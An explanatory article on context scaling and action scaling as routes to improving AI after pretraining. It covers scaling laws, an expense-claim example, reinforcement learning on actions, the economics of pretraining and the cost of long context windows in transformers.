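# Context scaling and action scaling: longer contexts and training on actions as ways to improve AI after pretraining

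## What the two terms mean, and the scaling that came before them

Context scaling and action scaling are two ways of improving an AI system other than building a bigger model and training it on more text. Context scaling gives the model more useful information when it answers or acts. Action scaling trains the model on records of work in progress: clicks, typed commands, the movements of a robot arm, and what happened after each. Both terms are new, and people use them loosely. They are easiest to understand by comparison with the older kind of scaling, which can be described by an equation.

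A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually pieces of words but can also represent patches of an image or mouse movements. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to predict the next token from those it has read. These change during training but not during ordinary use. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the ones before it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

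Suppose an employee comes back from Lisbon and asks an assistant that runs on such a model to file her expense claim. She has four receipts, one of them a blurry photograph in Portuguese. Her company's policy caps hotel prices. The finance system's web form requires a cost code for every item, and its save button is hard to find. The assistant might misread the blurry receipt, exceed the hotel cap because it has never seen the policy, or get stuck in the form. A bigger model, more context and more action data would help with different problems here.

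### The pretraining scaling law

Loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5%, as a geometric average.

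Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law in parameters, training text and compute. Multiplying one of these by a fixed factor reduces loss by a fixed proportion, as long as the other two aren't bottlenecks. Doubling the parameters cut loss by only about 5%. Returns diminished further when only the model or only the text kept growing.

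The 2020 estimates implied that a developer with ten times as much computing should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tasks, although Gopher had used the same amount of computing to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

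They also wrote loss as a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

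The constants printed in 2022 turned out to fit badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, refitted the curve, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made matters worse. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the 20 that Chinchilla itself had used. The refitted ones agree with 20. They are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, and putting some round numbers into the formula gives this:

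| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 |
| 1 trillion | 200 billion | 0.032 | 0.153 | 2.003 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 |

Making the model ten times larger on the same text lowers loss by about 0.09. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.04, and no model of any size gets below 1.970 without more text. Increasing both model size and text lowers loss further, but it takes more computing, which grows roughly as N times D. The first hundredfold increase in computing (first row to fourth) lowers loss by 0.18, and the second (fourth row to fifth) lowers it by 0.08. Over these two steps, the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token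 rises from 11.9% to 14.2% and then to 15.3%, against a ceiling of 16.2%.

The last rows may be unreliable. The underlying experiments stopped at about 16 billion parameters, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated in compute. The refit also gives E a standard error of 0.03, which is about as large as the whole size penalty at a trillion parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical fits whose slopes differ between regimes, which seems right. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

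Loss is also an imperfect measure of usefulness because it counts every token equally, while in an expense claim two or three digits matter more than the rest of the page. A modest fall in loss might therefore help the employee back from Lisbon a lot. A larger pretrained model would probably read Portuguese receipts better, contain more information about value-added tax and write a clearer description of the trip. But its training data wouldn't include the hotel cap if the finance department set it last month in an internal document. N and D are both fixed before she asks for anything, and the formula has no term for the information the model is given when she does.

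### Context scaling

A model's context consists of its instructions, the user's message, any documents, and everything else that has happened in the session so far. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. In its narrow sense, context scaling means making that window longer. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* is about scaling in this sense. It puts the growth in context lengths at 30 times a year and considers what would follow if a model could use 10 billion tokens. An advantage of the narrow sense is that window lengths are easy to compare.

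The computer scientist Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, argues for a wider one. Qiu writes a model as P(d | c), the probability of each possible decision d given the context c. A decision can be a single token, a chain of reasoning or an action. For the expense assistant, d might be "enter 142.50 under lodging" and c might be the request, the text of the receipts and a page of company policy. There are then three places to spend money:

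- The training budget pays for the model itself, the P in the expression. Pretraining falls here.
- The decision-time budget pays for computing while the model works on a particular decision, for instance drafting five versions of the claim and checking each against the receipts.
- The context-infrastructure budget pays for the systems that decide what ends up in c, such as a connection to the employee's mailbox, a search tool for the policy, and a store of her past claims.

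Context scaling means putting resources into the last of these. Qiu uses "deployment state" to mean the facts of the situation in which a system is working, including facts that are private or that arose after training. Qiu counts as context scaling any change, made with a stated amount of resources, in how well the system can obtain, encode, choose or keep deployment state for the model.

A longer window covers only part of that. Qiu gives the example of a million-token window full of static documentation, which raises the token count but may add very little. A needed fact can fail to help in four ways, which the expense claim illustrates. The hotel receipt may be in a mailbox that the assistant can't open (a failure of availability). The software may shrink the photograph until an 8 looks like a 3, or summarise the policy and lose the exception for trade fairs (fidelity). The search may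 return last year's policy and leave out this year's (selection). Or the right cap may be in the context and the model may still enter the wrong amount (utilisation). A longer window would help with some selection failures, because the software has less need to leave things out, but it wouldn't give the assistant access to the mailbox.

Qiu measures the value of a context by what happens when someone changes it:

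V(c; b) = E[U | c] − E[U | b]

Here U is how well the task went, E is the average over many attempts (not the E of the scaling law), and b is a baseline context for comparison. Suppose 60 of 100 test claims are accepted when the assistant has only the request and the receipts, and 85 are accepted when the software adds the relevant page of policy. If an accepted claim counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, the page adds an average of 0.25 per claim. This figure applies only to that model, set of claims and baseline.

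This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. Its definition of context is wide, covering storage, search, sensors and memory, which have no common unit, so nobody can plot "context" on one axis the way Hoffmann and colleagues plotted tokens. Qiu accepts this and doesn't claim a universal law. The closest thing to one is a set of curves for particular mechanisms, including one that fits performance on three tasks from training computing and prompt length. The budgets also overlap. When the assistant searches the mailbox, choosing the query is decision-time computing and bringing back the receipt is context infrastructure, so Qiu wants experimenters to hold two budgets fixed while varying the third. Still, the definition rightly centres on whether the task went better.

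*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides context scaling differently, into length and kind of material. Scaling length means going from thousands of tokens to millions while keeping the model's understanding of the whole coherent. Scaling the kind of material means adding images, audio, video and structured records to plain text, and then facts about time, place, the people involved, their intentions and their culture. In the survey's description, software assembles a context from instructions, outside knowledge, descriptions of available tools, memory of earlier sessions, the current state of the user or the world, and the request. For the claim, that could mean including the photograph itself as well as a transcript of it, and a record that her manager has already approved the hotel. The survey covers the components of a context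 well, but Qiu's version is more useful for judging whether adding one improved the result.

### Action scaling

"Action scaling" has no settled definition. Sequoia Capital's *Standard Intelligence*, a venture firm's profile of a start-up, uses "scale action data" to mean collecting more recordings of people using computers. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) use "action scaling" for a technique that does not change the model choosing the actions. The phrase can cover two kinds of training, imitating recorded actions and learning from the model's own attempts, and it can also cover taking more actions at run time, which is not training.

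All three involve trajectories, which are sequences of observations and actions from a person, a robot or a model carrying out a task. In the expense example, a trajectory might consist of a blank form, a click on "new claim", an empty date field, a typed date, an error message and a corrected date.

Imitation, or behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the action that a demonstrator took, given what the demonstrator saw. It is next-token prediction with actions in place of words. With enough recordings of clerks filing claims, the assistant could learn where the save button is without anyone writing it down. The start-up Standard Intelligence, in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, describes training a model called FDM-1 on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. Raw video doesn't include a list of keystrokes, so the company trained a separate model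 to infer the actions from the footage. Standard Intelligence says that FDM-1 "consistently improves with scale". There is independent reason to expect some such improvement, because *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* finds the same type of power law in imitation learning as in language. The constants depend heavily on the task, the model's architecture and how the raw data is turned into tokens, so a rule like 20 tokens per parameter may not carry over.

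In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and training adjusts its weights to make the attempts that scored well more likely. RL needs an environment, meaning software or a physical setting that responds to the model's actions and where someone can score the outcome. For the expense assistant, this could be a test copy of the finance system, with a point for every claim that passes the system's checks. The assistant might find a route through the form that no clerk used, or learn to recover from an error message that no recording contained. Using RL on language models at large scale is fairly new. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) dates the era of pretraining scaling to 2018–2023, when OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a massive shift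 in training methods since then.

Taking more actions at run time does not change a model's weights. Kang and colleagues tested an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. At every step, they sampled eight candidate commands from the agent's model, TMAX-9B, used a judge model to compare them, and executed only the winner. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, as the judge, the success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 50% to 68%. When TMAX-9B judged its own candidates by the same method, the rate reached 51%. TMAX-9B was evidently generating better commands than it usually executed, but most of the gain depended on a stronger model to select them.

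The other run-time approach is to let the agent take more actions. *IterResearch* (2025) reports a score rising from 3.5% to 42.5% as the number of interactions rose to 2,048. Such a large gain is not typical. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) ran five models in four domains and found that accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, partly because agents lost correct answers they had already reached as the history grew. For the employee, more actions at run time might mean that the assistant has to try six cost codes to find one that works. Unless the system saves what it found, the assistant will repeat the same six guesses for the next employee's claim.

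Real systems mix these kinds of scaling. *MiroThinker* (MiroMind Team, 2025) presents "interactive scaling" as a third dimension beside model size and context length, and its research agent makes up to 600 tool calls on a task. The agent learned to do this by imitating recorded trajectories, with recorded tool results in place of live ones, then through preference tuning, and then through reinforcement learning. It also needs context. The 600 calls fit into a window of about 256,000 tokens because the software keeps the model's thoughts and actions but drops all except the most recent tool results.

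## Why laboratories want longer contexts and records of action

A developer who follows the Chinchilla result needs ten times as much text to train a model ten times larger, and the supply of text is finite. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock of text, at a time when leading models were using around 15 trillion. That leaves room for 20 times as much text and, if model size grows in proportion, 400 times as much computing. The useful part of the stock is probably much smaller. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) claims that most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model have already been used for training or soon will be, though it gives no count.

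Developers can partly make up for a shortage of text by using more computing. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws apply when fresh text doesn't run out, which Weng (2026) calls the data-infinite region in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) instead held the dataset fixed and used more computing for larger models, repeated passes over the same text, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Loss kept falling as long as they also strengthened the settings that discourage a model from memorising its data.

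Extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10^29 arithmetic operations (FLOP), their law prescribes nearly 2 quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times the 250 billion that Chinchilla's ratio gives. This figure is very speculative, because they checked their training settings only up to 16 times the compute used to fit them. Still, the result suggests that a shortage of text would make progress more expensive well before stopping it.

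Some facts are missing from public text because they are private or new, like the hotel cap in the employee's expense policy. This was Qiu's reason for investing in context. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks these may be the most valuable facts. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that only real use can show a developer what happens inside the organisations that use its model and which mistakes the model makes there.

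### Months of work, counted in tokens

An assistant that starts every session afresh keeps making the same mistakes instead of improving over the first weeks as a new clerk would. Epoch AI calls the inability to keep acquiring knowledge after release one of the biggest obstacles to the usefulness of current systems, and proposes very long context windows as one way around it. The model would keep its whole work history in context and get better at the job by in-context learning, which doesn't change its weights.

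To estimate how long a context window this would require, Epoch AI assumes that the software records two images of the screen a second and that each image takes up 250 tokens. At 500 tokens a second, a million tokens cover 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Ten billion tokens cover 20 million seconds, or about eight months.

The eight-month figure is for recording that runs day and night. Ten billion tokens would hold nearly three years of a job worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A screen full of small text may need more than 250 tokens an image, as Epoch AI concedes, which would shorten that period. But an expense form hardly changes from one half-second to the next, so software that kept only the changes would need far fewer images and could cover a longer period.

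Text is much more compact. Epoch AI supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Rounding the daily total up to 100,000 and multiplying by 360 days gives about 35 million tokens a year. Without the rounding, and with 250 working days, it would be 22.5 million. At the two original rates, windows of different lengths would hold this much:

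| Context window (tokens) | Screen recording, 500 tokens a second | Reading and thinking, 100,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 1 billion | 556 hours | 27 years |
| 10 billion | 5,556 hours | 274 years |

The right-hand column leaves out whatever the person saw or did without putting it into words, such as where the save button was, so it is less encouraging than it looks. In response to this objection, Epoch AI suggests that a much larger context window would need less compression, and that a model could use idle time to reorganise what it had taken in. It offers no test of either proposal.

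Longer windows are also useful in training, which links context scaling to action scaling. In reinforcement learning, a model may have to work for a long time before it receives a score. Choosing a direction for a research project is an extreme case, since months can pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. The window has to hold the attempt, and the developer needs many attempts so that at least one succeeds and gives the model something to learn from. This takes time as well as computing, and the researcher Noam Brown, quoted by Epoch AI, points out that a laboratory can't choose its next experiments until the current ones finish.

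### Skills that nobody wrote down

Many people can do things that they have never described and perhaps couldn't. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives driving as an example. Its author passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while language models trained on the books about driving still can't drive. According to the article, Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. So practice teaches skills that reading doesn't, but machines currently need far more practice than people do.

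One way to capture unwritten skills is to record people using them, as Meta has done with its employees' computer use. Silver and Sutton, two reinforcement-learning researchers, want to go further, because these recordings are still human data. They argue that a model that imitates people may become competent but can't discover a theorem or technology that no person has found. For that, it needs what they call experience, which is data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. This data also improves as the agent does, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one didn't.

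Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton expect that, unlike chatbots, the agents of this "era of experience" will learn in one continuous stream over months or years, act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. Their rewards would come from those consequences. At present, an expert often rates an answer without seeing the result of following it, which limits the model to strategies that the expert can recognise as good. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can rate its recipe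 better than someone who has only read the recipe. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

But AlphaProof had an unusual advantage because its proof checker definitively accepted or rejected every attempt. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered games and simulators but not open-ended problems with many ill-defined goals. They propose a learned reward function that selects and combines measurements to suit what the user wants, and adjusts when the user is dissatisfied. They report no system that learns this way at scale, however. Exam results also take much longer to arrive than proof checks, and Silver and Sutton say the time that physical experience takes may slow AI progress.

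Their argument supports letting a model learn from its own attempts much more than it supports collecting recordings. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) similarly criticizes how most language agents are trained. They learn from expert demonstrations because many environments provide no usable reward, so they never see what their own actions would lead to. The paper proposes letting agents try their own actions and learn from the resulting states, even without a reward.

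### The bet on tasks and long windows

Patel describes how laboratories hope to combine these ideas. They would train a model on millions of tasks with checkable results, in thousands of environments, until it learned the general skill of making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The model could then learn any particular job from its context. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become productive, and laboratories hope to fit those six months of experience into the context window.

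At Epoch AI's rates, a record of six months of eight-hour days (125 days) would take 12.5 million tokens as text or 1.8 billion as a screen recording. The long-context tests in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, go up to 1 million tokens. The text record would be about 13 times that limit, and the screen recording about 1,800 times.

Supporters of the bet accept that the training is wasteful. Patel estimates that models learn from training examples a millionth as efficiently as people do, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. His doubts are about which skills this kind of training can teach. He argues that the developer has to be able to replay a task as well as check its result. A thousand agents can work on the same programming problem, each in its own copy of the software, but Amazon would block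 them if they all went through the checkout on its website, so somebody has to build a replica first. He thinks this is an underrated reason why computer use has improved more slowly than coding.

Replicas can be built, and Patel expects models to get good at building them. Computer use has also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. Patel's harder examples are winning a court case, helping a candidate win an election and building a business. The outcome may take years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed. Training on replayable tasks will help with such work only if the skills carry over.

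It is unsettled how far models generalise beyond what they trained on. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model may get worse when it serves longer contexts than it trained on. Patel tentatively takes this as a sign that even the step from short tasks to long ones isn't automatic. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra discussed the same problem on a panel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). If AI has not transformed the world by 2036, he said, his default technical explanation would be that models excelled at whatever people put into a benchmark or environment but never became as good at real work. He considers this unlikely, because training in environments already generalises to some extent. Patel's remaining objection is that whatever a model learns in its context window is wasted unless it is trained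 into the weights.

### Does pretraining still pay?

Private facts and unwritten skills would be reasons to invest in context and action even if pretraining could keep improving forever, but the argument from scarce text depends on pretraining having reached its limit. People who say it has may mean that the scaling law has failed, that companies have stopped increasing their spending on pretraining, or that each further tenfold increase in spending is worth less. The evidence suggests that the law has not failed. Spending did stall for a while, and returns were diminishing from the start.

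In late 2024, people began to say that scaling up pretraining was failing. In January 2025, Caputo cited press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and noted that some prominent researchers blamed the limited supply of data. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, launched the next month, seemed to confirm the reports. It was the company's first model larger than GPT-4, but its launch video showed it performing worse than o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much.

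But this compared GPT-4.5 with models that had benefited from two years of other improvements. To isolate the effect of pretraining, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted a curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models. Meta had released these models within eight months of one another, and they ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 scored at or above the level the curve predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. The test is rough because OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, and better training after the pretraining stage may have raised GPT-4.5's scores. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the law had broken.

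Post-training, meaning all the training that comes after pretraining, became a better use of extra money than more pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had previously used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale up post-training for reasoning models, which let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI therefore focused on post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark, and it covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total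 spending on research computing was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Chips were also a constraint. To continue the earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of that size would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

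The saving from post-training could not last. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would equal that budget after eight months, and further growth would then be as expensive as growth in pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected large pretraining runs to return, although You thought that a run of 10^27 FLOP was unlikely before 2027.

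There are signs that they returned in 2026, but the laboratories disclose little. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train", in remarks reproduced on the web page *GPT 6*. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does not disclose the model's size or compute.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is more suggestive. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a rise of about 8 points in two months, based on Anthropic's chart of its models on an index that combines many benchmarks. A rise of that size had previously taken around six months. Leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from the company's overall computing supply that training took about 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic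 attributes the gains to human research and withholds the details, so they could have come from a larger pretraining run or a better method.

The most direct evidence is a set of loss figures for base models, meaning models straight after pretraining. OpenAI published them in late 2026 as log-perplexity, another name for loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that this pattern is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and it changed how it divides text into tokens during the period. If the figures hold up, they suggest that progress in pretraining paused and then recovered.

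They don't show how much of the recovery came from scale, since a better training method also lowers loss. The start-up Magic says it has found such a method. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. These are the company's own measurements, and they also show diminishing returns. On private code, loss in bits per byte was 0.246 for a run labelled 10^21 FLOP, then 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 for runs at successive powers of ten. The last tenfold increase in computing lowered loss by about a third as much as the first.

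Whether a smaller gain is worth buying depends on how much the model costs to use. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output. tmychow argues that the economics eventually favour larger models again, because a smaller model that reasons at great length is also expensive to run, and because reinforcement learning has to cover one domain after another. Reinforcement learning also works much better on models with more pretraining. Magic began with long contexts, has since turned to pretraining, and believes that these two plus reinforcement learning for agents are enough to automate AI research.

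## How a context window is made longer, and what it costs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to let each token draw on the tokens before it. Attention makes a long context useful, but it also accounts for most of the extra computing resources a long context requires.

### Attention and the square of length

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, attention takes four steps:

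1. From each token's numbers, the layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would help at this position, the key represents the kind of information the token holds, and the value is the information itself.
2. The layer multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means a good match.
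3. It converts these scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It takes the average of the values, using these weights, and passes the result on.

In symbols, with q, k and v for the query, key and value and d for the number of entries in a key:

score(t, j) = q_t · k_j / √d

weight(t, j) = exp(score(t, j)) / Σ_i exp(score(t, i))

output(t) = Σ_j weight(t, j) v_j

Suppose the expense assistant is about to type the hotel amount, and only three earlier tokens matter: the hotel total on the receipt, which scores 3, a taxi fare, which scores 1, and the word "Lisbon", which scores 0. These scores give weights of 84%, 11% and 4%, so most of the information in the output is about the hotel total. Each layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own queries.

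Each attention head compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it, so a context of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head, or about half the square of n. That is roughly 500,000 comparisons for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. Making the context ten times longer increases this part of the work about a hundredfold.

The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length, so attention is a small share of the total in short contexts and the largest share in long ones. In an illustrative model with 70 billion parameters, 64 layers and 64 query heads of width 128, each comparison between two tokens takes 512 operations per head (a multiplication and an addition for each of the 128 numbers, once for the score and once for the value), or 2.1 million over all heads and layers. The remaining work takes about two operations per parameter, or 140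 billion per token. Attention therefore takes more computation than everything else once a token has about 67,000 others before it.

### The stored keys and values

A model writes one token at a time. The software keeps the keys and values of the context in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Reading the prompt and filling the cache is called prefill, and writing new tokens afterwards is called decoding.

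The cache saves computing but takes up a lot of memory. In the illustrative model, groups of query heads share keys and values, so that each layer has only 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 2 bytes a number, one token needs:

64 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes

A million tokens need 262 GB, and that is for one user's session. The cost of reading a prompt of each length, with full attention, is as follows:

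| Tokens in the prompt | Attention operations | All other operations | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 2.6 GB |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^16 | 26 GB |
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 262 GB |
| 10 million | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 2.6 TB |

Memory also limits speed, because the chips have to read the entire cache to produce each new token. At 8 terabytes a second, reading 262 GB takes 33 milliseconds, so the model could write at most 30 tokens a second even if computation took no time. A long session also occupies memory that the provider could otherwise use to serve other customers.

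### Positions the model has not trained on

The way a transformer marks position also makes its context window hard to lengthen. The scores above don't depend on where a token is, so position has to be added separately. Most transformers use rotary position encoding, which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish small distances, while others rotate so slowly that they don't complete a turn within the training length. Beyond that length, the slow pairs reach angles that didn't occur in training, and the model's output can degrade badly.

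The simplest remedy is to rescale the positions. To extend a model's context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, an engineer can divide every position by 8, so that token 32,000 gets the angles of position 4,000. Neighbouring tokens are then only an eighth of a position apart and harder to distinguish. Later methods therefore rescale the slow rotations and leave the fast ones mostly unchanged.

Rescaling needs little or no extra training, but it doesn't teach a model to use distant text. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) cites evidence that a model can't use the full nominal length of its context window when it has had too little training on long distances between tokens. Such distances are rare even in long documents. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 4,095 pairs are one step apart, but only one pair is 4,095 steps apart.

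So developers also train on long documents, usually late in training. With full attention, the illustrative model would need about eight times as much computing per token to train on sequences of a million tokens as on sequences of 4,096. Starting with short sequences therefore reduces the computing needed for most of the training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training that began with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million. DeepSeek made a particular effort to collect long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports.

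DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model that started training with a context of 64,000 tokens and moved to a million after 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens. The remaining 11 trillion, about a quarter of the total, were used at the final length, whereas context extension had previously been a brief stage at the end of training. The longer stage was practical because these models don't use full attention.

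### Reading less of the context

In sparse attention, each token attends to only part of the context. The difficulty is choosing which part. *DeepSeek-V4* alternates two kinds of layer that handle this differently.

The first kind of layer merges the keys and values of every four neighbouring tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small component called an indexer gives each entry a rough relevance score, and full attention then reads only the highest-scoring entries (1,024 of them in the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The second kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800 entries, few enough to read them all. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens in their original form, since recent text usually matters most.

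For the expense assistant, the first kind of layer could find the clause about hotel prices, while the second kind supplies a rough overview of the whole policy. Qiu's selection failure can also occur inside the model. If the indexer gives the hotel clause a low score, the first kind of layer never processes it, even though it is in the context window.

The indexer still scans every entry for every new token, so the total work grows with the square of length. Scanning now takes much less computation because the indexer works on compressed entries at low precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reduces the computation further. The first indexer in the second half of the network searches the full context and selects a pool of up to 16,384 candidates, and the later indexers in that half search only this pool. The report estimates that writing a token with a million tokens of context takes only a quarter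 more computation than with 4,000.

This figure is impressive for a million tokens, but if the extra quarter comes from scanning the full context, it grows in proportion to length. At the 10 billion tokens that Epoch AI considered, the scan for each token would take 2,500 times as much computing as everything done for a token in a short context, so a window of that size would need another way to search.

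A layer with a fixed-size state avoids the search. It folds each new token into one block of numbers that never grows, rather than keeping an entry for every token, so the millionth token takes the same computation and memory as the thousandth. The disadvantage is that the layer has to discard information before the user's request arrives. A cost code on page 3 may be gone by the time the model has to enter it on the form. Designers therefore often combine such layers with others that can access earlier tokens directly.

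DeepSeek's 128-token windows are a simple version of the same idea, and the company's serving software manages them as a fixed-size state. In principle, stacking layers with these windows lets information travel further, because each layer can pass it along another 128 tokens, for a total of 2,560 tokens over 20 layers. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier work showing that these layers have a real effect only over a much shorter distance, so they can't replace attention to the whole context.

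### Storing less of it

Designers can shrink the cache by making each entry smaller, keeping fewer entries per token, and letting several layers share one set of entries. The savings multiply when these methods are combined. Reading fewer entries doesn't shrink the cache if the model still has to store them all.

*DeepSeek-V4* compares its cache with a common configuration, also used in the illustrative model, of 8 key-value heads of width 128 at 2 bytes per number. At a million tokens, the DeepSeek-V4 cache needs about 2% as much memory. For the illustrative model, that would mean about 5 GB instead of 262 GB.

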